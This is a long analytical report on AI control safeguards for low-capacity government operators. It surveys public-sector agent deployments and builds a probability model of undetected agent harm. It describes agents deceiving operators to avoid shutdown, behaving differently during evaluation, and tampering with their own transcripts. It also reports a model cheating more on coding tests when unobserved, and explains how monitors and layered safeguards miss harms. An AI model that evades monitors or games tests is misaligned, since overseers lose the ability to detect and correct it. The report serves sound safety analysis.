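# AI control safeguards that low-capacity state operators lack

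## What the safeguards require and who lacks them

AI control means putting safeguards around an AI system that should work even if the model is untrustworthy. The safeguards restrict what the system can access and record what it does, so that people can stop it and repair any damage. Most work on AI control assumes an operator with money and its own security engineers, but public bodies with far fewer resources may also come to run such systems. Almost no study directly measures which safeguards these bodies could operate and how much more likely harm is to go unnoticed where they can't.

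### Agents and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text that responds to text with text) chooses and carries out actions through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the idea with four levels of software for booking a meeting. At the first level, the software suggests free times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation and waits for approval. At the third, it takes an instruction to arrange a meeting next week, books it, logs what it did and tells the user. At the fourth, it also monitors people's calendars and moves the meeting when they change. From the third level on, the software can act without anyone reviewing the action first.

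Misbehaviour is any harmful action an agent takes that its operator did not authorise. Sometimes the agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its operator did not intend. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might switch off security updates because they force restarts.

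An agent can also make mistakes while pursuing the right aim. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, mentions appointments booked for the wrong date and an invented inventory figure that results in orders that are far too large or too small in later steps. The Government of Canada guide describes a help-desk agent that should only draft replies but starts closing cases during a busy period, because the ticketing software marks a case as resolved after certain actions.

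Whether an agent loses a person's case by mistake or on purpose makes little difference to that person, but it affects how likely anyone is to notice. An agent that makes a plain mistake has no reason to hide it, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. A safeguard that catches careless mistakes may therefore be less effective against an agent with aims of its own.

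### The control layers

A control layer is one of several safeguards that prevent, record, detect or reverse an agent's harmful actions. Official guidance describes the layers in some detail but almost never gives their costs, so a ministry has to infer much of the cost from the work involved.

The first safeguard is to limit permissions. Under the rule of least privilege, an agent's account gets only the access its task needs, so a calendar agent sees only the meetings of the person who asked. IMDA prefers to enforce this in the access system because written instructions to the agent are less reliable. It adds that officials should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Permission limits take little computing power, but they require a current register of accounts, someone to review it as jobs change, and a rule on who may authorise an agent to act for the office.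 Where staff share passwords or keep the access of posts they left years ago, an agent's access will have the same faults.

A sandbox is an environment separated from live systems, where an agent's errors do no outside harm. Operators can test an agent there before release, or confine it there for risky jobs such as running code. A sandbox requires spare servers and software, and engineers to keep it matched to the live system, since IMDA wants a test environment to mirror the live one as closely as possible. A ministry that wants realistic data also needs a lawful way to copy citizens' records, or the skill to create convincing fake ones.

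An action log is a record of what an agent did, when, and under which account. For each use of a tool, the Government of Canada guide calls for recording the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of input in a system that the agent cannot change. A tamper-evident log goes further, because it is built so that an auditor can detect whether entries were later deleted or altered. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company among IMDA's case studies, records every step its payroll agent takes, including blocked actions, in a tamper-evident ledger. Storage costs money, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents' logs grow large and repetitive, which makes it hard to extract useful information. The operator therefore needs both storage and staff who can interpret the logs. It also needs record-keeping rules on how long to keep a log and privacy rules on what to leave out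 of it.

Because agents can work faster than people can watch, operators have reason to use a monitor model, a second model that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run. The operator pays for extra computing or a second subscription, and somebody who knows the office's work has to write the policy and decide what to flag. If the monitor runs on an outside company's computers, the ministry also needs legal authority to send its records there.

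A reviewer examines flagged or sampled actions and decides whether they were wrong. Guidance generally also calls for a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions in advance. At Dayos, a software company that sells automation and is profiled by IMDA, an agent closes about 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. A qualified engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix in another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, so about 40% of requests still need an engineer. The Government of Canada guide asks departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need and how they will resource it, and to name an official who is accountable for the agent. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse an agent's actions. IMDA suggests tracking how often they overrule the agent, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping.

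Testing means running an agent through realistic, awkward and hostile cases before release. Each case must be run many times because the same input can produce different actions. When Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent on applications for social assistance, it included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases, and the testers learned why by reading its reasoning at each step. Such testing requires a sandbox and specialists with time to read the agent's reasoning. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, a problem that more money does not remove.

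Shutdown stops the agent, and rollback returns a system to its state before a harmful action. The Government of Canada guide calls for an off switch outside the agent and a recovery plan. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which publishes a technical standard for government bodies, adds that an agent that nobody has properly retired can keep its access and continue acting. The operator needs working backups, staff who have practised restoring them, and an official with the authority to halt a service at short notice. Some actions, such as sending a letter, cannot be undone, and the Canadian guide advises having lawyers identify the uses that are unsuitable for that reason.

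The layers depend on one another. A monitor model needs logs to read, and even a good backup does not help until someone notices the damage. An operator that lacks one layer may lose the use of others it has paid for.

### What counts as low capacity

All this guidance depends on basic security measures that a public body may lack even before it adopts AI. The Australian Signals Directorate document ends with security prerequisites for any organisation that plans to use agents, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job is done, and regularly tested incident-response plans. Even when these are in place, it advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

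A low-capacity operator is a public body that lacks the staff, systems or institutions to run the control layers. National income isn't part of the definition because it is a poor guide to any single office's capacity. A central bank that settles payments every day has strong reasons to keep security staff, tight access rules and tested backups. A rural ministry in the same country may have one technician, a few old machines and nobody whose job includes reading logs. A town council in a rich country might resemble the ministry more than the bank. Capacity also depends on outside institutions, such as a supreme audit institution, the national body that audits government, which can raise questions about an agent that the office running it would prefer to avoid.

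Operators can also rely on capacity elsewhere in government. The Government of Canada guide encourages departments to use shared systems where they can, and IMDA describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, began setting up central logging while only its own staff had coding agents, before giving other agencies access to them. A small ministry supported by an agency like GovTech may be able to run most of the layers. The definition is meant for ministries without that support, which could not.

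### Three ways to get a model

A state can pay for a hosted model, which runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company and is accessed over the internet. The company holds the model, can withdraw it, and may monitor it for misuse, but it cannot tell whether a particular pension payment was correct. The ministry still has to manage permissions inside its databases and handle review and restoration. If the company supplies the whole agent and not only the model, the ministry may see even less of what happens. IMDA advises such buyers to ask for records of tool use and access keys with narrow permissions, and to reduce what the agent does if the supplier offers neither. That advice assumes the buyer knows what to ask for and has some bargaining power.

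Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run the model without the developer. Whoever runs it is responsible for every layer of safeguards, although renting a cloud company's computers can restore some logging and an off switch. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report on such models, points out that nobody can recall the files after release and that users can remove the built-in safeguards. Users can also weaken these safeguards by accident through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to new material, and standard evaluations often miss the damage. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own forms or a local language could therefore make it less safe without seeing any sign of the change.

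A state's remaining option is to steal the files of a closed model, buy them from a thief, or receive them from an ally. A thief gets the model without the developer's monitoring and has nobody to ask for help when an agent behaves strangely. A transfer from an ally could include engineers and monitoring tools, but only if the ally agrees to provide them.

### Whether weak operators matter

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that accidentally loses control of its AI endangers every other state. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and model files away from rogue actors, including terrorist groups and "small pariah states". The first argument concerns powers racing for dominance, while the second is mostly about deliberate misuse. The worry about low-capacity operators combines the risk of accidents with the spread of capable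 models. As these models spread, they reach more public bodies that mean no harm but cannot run the safeguards, and each of these bodies is another place where an accident could start and go unnoticed.

When AI safety researchers argued about open models online in 2025, the main objection to focusing on them was that dangerous behaviour should appear first in leading laboratories, which have the most capable models, and give the world some warning before similar models spread. One researcher added that it helps if the more powerful developers control their models even while others do not, because controlled models can defend against uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources. Limits on computing power also support the objection. Anyone can download the files, but a poor state is unlikely to have the chips to run many copies of a large model, which limits the scale of anything it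 loses control of.

The other side doubted that governments would get enough warning. Laboratories had made few firm promises to disclose what they found in unreleased models, and researchers disagreed about what evidence should cause alarm. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap in late 2026 is still a matter of months, which leaves governments little time to agree on rules. Models can also gain abilities after release. One participant noted that by early 2025, people could cheaply retrain Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024, on about a thousand worked examples to reason at length before answering.

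On catastrophe, the objection is probably right that a leading laboratory will have the most dangerous model first. It applies much less to ordinary public harm. An agent can wrongly stop benefits or overwrite a land register without any ability unique to the newest models. A well-controlled model in a distant laboratory also can't defend that register if the ministry has given it no access and keeps no log for it to inspect.

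## Reports and surveys of AI agents in government

Public bodies that already run agents are hard to count because governments and researchers use the same words for very different systems. *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) points to a review of 91 highly cited papers, most of which did not specify the AI system they studied. Official titles don't help much either. Albania gave an AI system the rank of minister in 2025, but the rank alone does not indicate what the software can do.

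The important difference for control is between a chat assistant, which only gives answers, and an agent, which can change records or send documents. A farmer can at least see a bad answer from a chat assistant, but an agent's wrong entry in a register may go unnoticed. It also matters whether a system is in daily use, on trial or only promised, and a single announcement can mix all three.

### Systems in daily use

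Kisan e-Mitra, a voice assistant from India's agriculture ministry, answers farmers' questions about income support, crop insurance and credit in 11 languages. It handles more than 8,000 queries a day and had answered over 9.5 million by March 2026, according to Kannan in *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously*. It is still a chat assistant, and Kannan treats checking documents and processing grievances as work that agents could take on in the future.

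A few governments already have AI agents that take actions. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports two live examples that Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, described in November 2026. Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire. Ukraine's Diia.AI lets people request an income certificate in a chat and delivers it to their account on the government portal. Ukraine is far poorer than Abu Dhabi, so less wealthy governments can use agents too, although Ukraine already had a well-developed portal to build on.

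Both agents do narrow work, but people would discover their errors in different ways. A wrong income certificate goes to the person who asked for it, who can complain. TAMM AutoGov acts before anyone asks, so if it misses a card, the holder may not find out until they need to use it.

Eichholtzer also rated how well existing identity systems can answer the questions a government service should ask before it lets an agent act for someone. The systems are strong at confirming who approved an action, partly able to establish whom the agent is acting for, and weak at proving that a person may represent a company. The check on whether an action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built". Estonia's identities for agents are one attempt to fill this gap. A ministry's own internal agent is a simpler case because the ministry grants the authority itself, though the ministry still has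 to keep track of what it granted.

### Agreements with AI companies

In February 2026 the Government of Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Developer teams across government get Claude and Claude Code, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands, along with training and usage credits. The agreement also covers support for the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths, and an education programme with 2,000 Claude licences for educators. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the same plan. Neither announcement gives the number of developers or names the systems they will work on.

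Claude Code is an agent, but it works on software rather than on individual people's cases. Its mistakes could still reach the public through a health or payment system if nobody tests the code before release. The most important safeguards for Rwanda's developers are therefore a sandbox, code review and a working backup.

Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government. But Who is Accountable?*, objects that no outside body had to review Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic. No rule requires a parliament, an international organisation or civil society to examine such commercial AI partnerships, whereas review boards must examine clinical trials that drug companies run with health ministries. The memorandum is non-binding, but Sofi expects the dependence it creates to last, and asks who would be accountable if Anthropic retired a model, raised its prices or changed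 how it handles data. Sofi considers Rwanda one of East Africa's most deliberate adopters of technology, and warns that the stakes would be higher if the next government to sign were less able to judge the terms.

Sofi's point about missing review rules is stronger than the claim of dependence on Anthropic. Sofi describes Anthropic as essential infrastructure for three parts of the state only a month after the signing, and gives no figures on use. An outside review of the contract could push a government to ask for logs and a way to leave while it still has bargaining power, though it would not catch a misbehaving agent.

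Kenya's agreement with Anthropic is at an earlier stage. Pulse Kenya's *Kenya signs AI deal with Anthropic as Ruto leads UN delegation* (2026) reports that the two sides signed a joint declaration in New York on 22 September 2026. The declaration covers skills, research, public-sector uses, and AI safety and evaluation, with pilots to follow. Kenyan law, including its data protection and cybersecurity rules, will govern any later programme that involves access. The report mentions no specific tools, budget or start date, so the declaration is not evidence that any agent is in use.

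The Philippines has given its officials more AI tools, though most are not agents. In June 2026 its Department of Information and Communications Technology announced a programme with Google, which Computer Weekly covered in *Philippine government taps Google Cloud to deploy AI agents* (2026). The first step is to give staff Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace AI product. Verdict's *Philippines DICT taps Google Cloud for enterprise AI in government* reports that more than 50,000 public servants already had access, while Biometric Update's *Philippines pushes AI-powered government as eGovPH adoption surges* describes access for the same 50,000 as planned. Both give a target of over 200,000 within 18 months. One suggested use is to search several systems for every pending building permit application, which changes nothing in those systems. The department also planned to build agents for the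 public that would schedule health centre visits and guide people through disaster aid rules.

In September 2026, the Philippine government launched eGovAI, a set of public tools inside its eGovPH app, and presented it as a way to automate transactions. However, Philstar's *Government launches AI on eGovPH superapp* (2026) describes what amounts to a chat assistant, with features that mostly produce answers or text. It answers questions about services, translates between Philippine languages, gives crop advice and extracts text from documents.

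Real agents in the same app could affect many users and government systems. The app has 56 million downloads and brings together services from more than 1,300 government systems, and heavy use has already caused a five-hour outage. The government plans to track staff usage, productivity, cost savings and satisfaction, but these measures would not reliably reveal that an agent had changed the wrong record. By June, 56 Philippine agencies had joined a cyber defence alliance with central monitoring. The alliance looks for attacks, but its staff and tools might later help small agencies monitor their agents.

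### The Emirates as a well-funded contrast

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that it would run half of its government services on AI agents within two years. *Beware of Government by AI*, by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, quotes the plan as saying that AI becomes an "executive partner" that analyses, decides and executes in real time.

The first agents, launched in May, sound more modest. According to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, one supports procurement teams, one helps verify data in tax audits, and one finds information for staff who deal with customers. The fourth, which comes closest to acting alone, manages IT services and assists technical teams. More than 400 officials are responsible for the strategy, and the government plans to train 80,000 workers to use agents. A rural ministry with one technician has nothing comparable. But training people to use agents is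 different from paying people to check them, and The National does not report how many reviewers there are.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless and argue that no training programme could remove the risks in two years. They write that an agent's mistake, unlike a caseworker's, can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, and that its cause is hard to trace when each step builds on the last. Their evidence comes from older automated systems that wrongly accused benefit claimants or cut disabled people's care in the Netherlands, Australia and the United States. These cases show that wealthy governments can also fail to catch their errors early. But they are all known failures, so they can't show how often such systems fail, and the software was simpler than today's agents.

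### What the surveys found

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, asked governments about AI in their central administrations in 2023 and 2024. Every member except Germany and the United States took part. *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026) reports that 35 of the 36 countries said they used AI in at least one area of government. The share using it for internal work rose from 70% in the previous survey to 86%, and the share using it in public services rose from 67% to 75%. About two-thirds use generative AI, most often to help staff draft, search and summarise. The figures do not separate agents from other AI.

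Far fewer governments have controls on AI than use it. Fourteen countries require a risk assessment before deployment, 12 have internal committees that review AI, and 11 audit systems after deployment. The country tables show that 17 of the 36, including Denmark, Finland and Sweden, reported none of the three. Six countries applying for membership also answered. Peru reported having review committees, and none of the six reported auditing systems or requiring risk assessments.

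The survey measures whether a government has rules and committees, which is only loosely related to whether anyone reads an agent's logs. Individual agencies may do checks that no central rule requires, and a country with all three controls may apply them badly. The survey therefore does not show that Denmark's public bodies cannot control an agent.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) covers many more poor countries and does not depend on governments' own answers. Researchers assessed 135 countries by looking for public evidence of AI rules and activities between November 2023 and September 2025, and a separate team checked their findings. Only 18% of countries require government bodies to disclose their algorithmic systems, the lowest result for any policy area in the index. Rules for fair and accountable purchasing of AI exist in 26%, and such rules matter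 when a ministry has to ask a supplier for logs and narrow permissions.

Where a country had a framework on a topic, the researchers found evidence of action on it in 55% of cases. The figure for developing countries was 45%. Much of this activity was training. Seventy countries ran courses or workshops, compared with 28 that had independent oversight bodies and 22 with monitoring and evaluation systems. This is roughly what one would expect from governments short of money and staff, since courses are cheaper and easier to start than a permanent office that can order an agent to stop.

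Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) studied how oversight works inside government offices, which neither survey did. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, they interviewed six German officials at three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. They found that well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it. Few of the organisations had logging or oversight requirements specific to AI, and only one official mentioned an AI governance body with formal authority.

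The interviews also showed that oversight mostly stopped between approvals, which project teams requested from the data protection or security unit when they started a project, used new data or added a feature. This may be tolerable for software that does the same thing every day, but an agent can take a harmful action on any day between approvals. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that departments using agents must do much of the continuous checking themselves. The officials said that staff outside digital units were short of digital skills and time, and that extra oversight duties felt like a burden. Some teams reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to the compliance units.

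The sample was small, with six people who all came from a certificate course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably know more about AI than most officials. They described oversight of digital projects in general, which the researchers then compared with what agents would need. The study cannot give a rate for Germany, let alone for a poorer country, but it makes it harder to assume that ministries in a rich state already have continuous oversight. A very small ministry might avoid the friction between separate units because it has no compliance unit.

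### What national surveys miss

A government can only report the AI it knows about. Just three OECD countries (Australia, Canada and Estonia) require agencies to enter their AI uses in a central register, and ten more have voluntary registers. Elsewhere, the official answering a survey may have no complete list to consult. The OECD also notes that public servants use AI tools at work through personal accounts, with or without permission. Survey answers can also reflect intentions rather than practice. Half of the countries said they adopt AI on evidence of likely efficiency or savings, but only 28% had measured the effects of any AI use.

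Public evidence favours governments that keep secrets. In their index, Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries, including Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, the rule of law or democracy. More than half of the 35 had evidence of mass biometric surveillance. The researchers acknowledge that open countries may look worse because their misuse is easier to document. A state with no logs, weak courts and few journalists could appear to have no misuse in the same index.

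The surveys are also old for this purpose. Responses to the OECD survey end in December 2024, before any of the agreements with Anthropic and Google described here. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) says that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe, but this is the shared judgement of officials from several governments, not a measurement. A useful survey would ask each public body which agents can change its records, who holds the logs, and when someone last read them.

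### Models that states run themselves

None of these reports and surveys documents a low-capacity state running its own agents on an open-weight model. The nearest evidence comes from the OECD, which counts 14 member countries with a type of AI infrastructure that usually involves running their own models. Spain, for example, funds its own public language models. The OECD also mentions governments hosting Meta's Llama models. But its count covers models rather than agents, and most of the countries are rich.

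This is weak evidence that no such agents exist. Rwanda's agreement is known because a company and a ministry both wanted to publicise it. A technician who downloads an open-weight model and connects it to an office database needs no contract and may have no reason to tell anyone outside the office.

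## A probability model of undetected misbehaviour

Surveys that can miss whole agents will also miss an agent's individual mistakes, so nobody has a count of the harms that public bodies fail to notice. A probability model can show how that count depends on each safeguard and which safeguards to repair first, though it can't provide the count for a real ministry. The values for the two operators below are illustrative, not measured.

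### The formula

Suppose an agent takes N actions in some period, and each has a chance p of causing harm unless something stops it. With no safeguards, the expected number of harms is N × p. If permission limits and sandboxes block a share b of these, the expected number falls to N × p × (1 − b).

The office discovers one of the remaining harms only if four steps all succeed. The action log has to capture the action (with probability l), a monitor model or a simple rule has to flag it (f), a reviewer has to examine the flag (r), and the reviewer has to recognise that the action was wrong (k). Recognising it can include working out whether the agent or a colleague was responsible. The chance of internal detection, D, is the product of the four:

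D = l × f × r × k

People outside the office, such as claimants, journalists and auditors, notice a share e of the harms that the office misses. This gives:

undetected harms = N × p × (1 − b) × (1 − D) × (1 − e)

The formula ignores the size of each harm, so a misspelt name counts as much as a cancelled pension. It also ignores delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent's run ended two and a half hours after that. An agent that takes one action a minute would take another 150 in that time, but the formula would still count the original harm as detected.

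### Two operators

Imagine two offices whose agents would each cause 100 harms if nothing stopped them, so N × p = 100.

| | Strong operator | Low-capacity operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harms blocked (b) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Logged (l) | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Flagged (f) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reviewed (r) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Recognised (k) | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Internal detection (D) | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Noticed by outsiders (e) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
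| Undetected harms | about 3 | about 61 |

The strong operator blocks 90 of the 100 harms and finds 6 of the 10 that get through. Outsiders notice about 1 of the other 4, so about 3 stay unknown. The low-capacity operator lets 70 harms through and finds 2 of them. Outsiders find about 7 more, and about 61 stay unknown.

The strong operator would know of about 7 incidents and the weak one about 9. On those counts alone, the two offices would look about equally safe, although the strong operator's agent had caused 10 harms and the weak operator's 70. A low incident count is therefore poor evidence of safety unless the office can show that it would have noticed other incidents.

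### Which repairs help

Now suppose the weak operator has money to raise some of its values to the strong operator's level.

| What the weak operator repairs | Undetected harms left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 |
| Logging alone | 59 |
| Flagging alone | 59 |
| Review alone | 57 |
| Recognition alone | 60 |
| All four detection steps | 25 |
| Permission limits alone | 9 |
| Permission limits and all four detection steps | 4 |

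Repairing the log almost doubles D, but only from 3% to 6%, because most of the newly logged harms still go unflagged or unread. The steps are complements, so improving one helps more when the others already work well. The better log alone reduces the office's undetected harms by about 2, but it would reduce them by about 19 if the other three steps already worked well. D also cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest step. An office that reviews 30% of its flags cannot detect more than 30% of the harms that get through, however good its software is.

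Good records do not guarantee detection, even at Anthropic, which has far more money and engineers than any ministry in this position. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not notice when its agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing, including three cases in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic had transcripts of the runs. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In the formula, l was high but D was close to zero for this kind of harm, and outside news prompted the discovery.

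Permission limits help so much more because they reduce every later number and do not depend on anyone reading anything. They also prevent harm instead of only revealing it, as detection does. But a value of 0.9 may be unachievable for some agents. An agent that decides on benefits needs access to the benefits system, and a permission limit cannot block its wrong decisions without also blocking the right ones if both use the same screen. Limits work best against harms outside the agent's task, such as a calendar agent deleting files.

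Outsiders are the other cheap source of help. If the weak operator could raise e from 0.1 to 0.6, about 27 harms would stay undetected, almost as few as if it repaired all four internal steps. That increase might be realistic for missing payments if claimants have somewhere to complain, but much less so for overpayments or wrong entries in a register.

### Reading a random sample

An office without a monitor model can still read some of its agent's actions at random. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, 10 of them are harmful, and a reviewer reads 200. Each harmful action has a 98% chance of falling outside the sample. The chance that all 10 fall outside it is about 0.98 to the power of 10, or 82%, so the reviewer has an 18% chance of reading at least one. If the reviewer recognises half of the harmful actions they read, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 10%.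 To have a 95% chance of reading at least one harmful action, the reviewer would have to read about 2,600 actions.

A clean sample is also weak reassurance. If the reviewer reads 200 actions and correctly judges all of them harmless, the true rate of harm is probably below 1.5%, but there could still be up to about 150 harmful actions among the 10,000.

Sampling works much better against frequent faults. With 100 harmful actions in the month, the reviewer would have an 87% chance of reading at least one. A single discovery can expose many others, because agents' harms tend to repeat. Only 14 of the 208 harmful sessions in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) were rare slips, where the same model caused harm in fewer than three of five repeats. Once a reviewer finds one wrong payment, it makes sense to look for every similar case, if the office has a searchable log.

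The same repetition makes the average misleading. An agent may do no harm for months and then mishandle hundreds of cases after a form changes. A reviewer who reads 200 actions from a single week could miss all of these errors, so the sample should cover the entire period.

### False alarms and the review queue

A monitor model can check all 10,000 actions. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. If the office has time to review only 40 of these 209 flags and picks them at random, its reviewers will see, on average, fewer than 2 of the 9 flagged harmful actions.

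Harmless actions are so common that a 2% false-alarm rate fills most of the review queue with false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions, the queue would shrink to about 49 flags, and the same 40 reviews would cover about 7 real harms. At this lower rate, a less sensitive monitor that caught 70% of harms would still give the reviewers about 6. An office with few reviewers may therefore do better with a monitor that misses more harms but raises fewer false alarms.

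In practice, more sensitive monitors usually raise more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared models as monitors and found that those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms. Commercial models were more often among the best balanced, while open-source models tended to do badly on at least one of the two measures. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) found that the balance also depended on the rule for combining a monitor's judgements. Its own rule flagged a session if the monitor called any action malicious or three actions suspicious. Changing such a rule takes almost no resources, but somebody has to know how many flags the office can handle.

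The flagging and review values in the formula therefore depend on each other. An office that makes its monitor more sensitive may raise f but lower r. A growing workload has a similar effect. If the agent's workload doubles to 20,000 actions and the office still has time for only 40 reviews, the number of harms doubles but reviewers still see fewer than 2 of them.

Large AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. They calculate that a team working at that pace could need years to review 5,000 flags from one incident. At exactly 50 a week it would take 100 weeks, though reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency. The strong operator's review value of 0.9 is therefore very optimistic if it means that a person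 reads nine flags in ten. It is plausible only for an office that has few flags or lets software do most of the reviewing.

### When safeguards fail together

The case for layered safeguards usually depends on multiplying their failure probabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts from a safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. If failures were independent, five such safeguards would all fail at the same time once in ten billion times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers but nobody calculates how much each contributes, and warns that the multiplication needs correcting when failures are not independent.

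In a common-cause failure, one event disables several layers at once. In a ministry with a single technician, one administrator account might run the agent, set its permissions and hold its log. If the agent gains access to that account, or the technician makes a serious mistake with it, the permission limits, log and monitor can fail together.

Suppose this happens in 5% of cases at the strong operator. Five of the 100 potential harms then bypass every internal safeguard, and outsiders notice one of them. The normal layers miss about 3 of the other 95, so the total undetected rises from about 3 to 7. If the shared account were involved in 30% of cases, the total would be about 26. The low-capacity operator's total rises only from 61 to 63 in the 5% case, because it had little protection to lose. Common causes therefore matter most to an office that has good safeguards but has put one person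 in charge of all of them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure of this kind at Anthropic, in which a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of flagged chats. Finding those chats later meant going back to the raw transcripts. The failure involved people's conversations with a model rather than an agent's actions, but it shows how a single setting can remove both a safeguard and the evidence that it is missing.

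The obvious remedy is to keep the record where neither the agent nor its administrator can change it. Ghosh (2026) demonstrated the benefit in *Truthgate*, using scripted agents. When an agent altered the transcript in its own workspace, an automated check of that transcript missed the misbehaviour, but the same check caught it in a copy kept elsewhere. The demonstration shows a weakness in the record-keeping, but it isn't evidence that agents commonly tamper with their records, since a real model never altered its transcript in 40 further runs. A small ministry could get much of the benefit if an audit office or a central technology agency held a copy of its log.

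Layers can also fail together without sharing an administrator, because the same cases are difficult for each of them. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this with 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Two AI models that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their errors were independent. They both missed 5.2%, roughly as expected if half of each model's misses had a shared cause. Pairing a model with a filter made of fixed text patterns worked much better. The filter alone missed 13.4%, but both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

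This is encouraging for a poor office, since a list of forbidden patterns costs less to run than another model. Across four groups of three models, Yang also found that adding the filter caught 86 harmful actions the models had let through, while adding a fourth model caught 22. These figures count a referral to a human as a miss, and the filter's advantage is smaller if a reviewer is available to take the referrals. The filter also missed 53% of harmful actions in an area its rules had not been written for, so a ministry would need patterns for its own systems. The test did not include anyone trying to get around the safeguards.

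Software engineers found the same problem before modern AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's finding that programs written separately for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also cites recent work in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs added less than half the reliability it would have added with independent failures.

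Dependence can sometimes reduce undetected harm. A harm goes unnoticed only if the permission limits, the office and outsiders all fail, so shared failures among these three leave more harms undetected. Within the office, however, detection requires four steps to succeed, so it is more likely if they tend to succeed on the same cases. If the weak operator keeps its best logs on payments and also assigns its reviewers to payments, its D could be far above 3%. The review step limits D to 30%, and at that level undetected harms would fall from 61 to 44. If its reviewers watch payments while the agent damages a land register that has no log, D could be zero for the harms that matter.

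An office could avoid the problem by measuring each step only on the cases that passed the previous one. Multiplying those values gives D exactly. The calculation requires independence only when the monitor's score comes from one test and the reviewers' score from another.

### Whether expected detection deters an agent

So far p has been a fixed number, but for people it depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. An official who expects auditors to find a theft is less likely to steal. In the standard economic account of deterrence, a person breaks a rule when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the penalty is five times the gain, any chance above 20% should deter. Counting detection by outsiders, the strong operator detects 68% of the harms that get past its permission limits and the weak one detects 13%. Only the strong operator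 would deter that person, so low capacity would lead to more attempts as well as less detection.

This reasoning does not transfer easily to agents. An agent that makes an honest mistake is not weighing risks, so the prospect of detection will not stop it. An agent also has no salary or reputation to lose, although its operator can shut it down, which a misaligned agent may try to avoid. Many agents begin each task with no memory of the last one, so being caught will not change their later behaviour unless somebody changes their instructions or permissions.

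Ghosh tested directly how expecting detection affects cheating. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 received 60 programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. It cheated on 22. When its instructions included an added sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript, it cheated on 8. It cheated on 6 when the added sentence either announced a human review or said only "This session is recorded". When the sentence told it not to write special cases for the tests, without mentioning observation, it cheated on 1.

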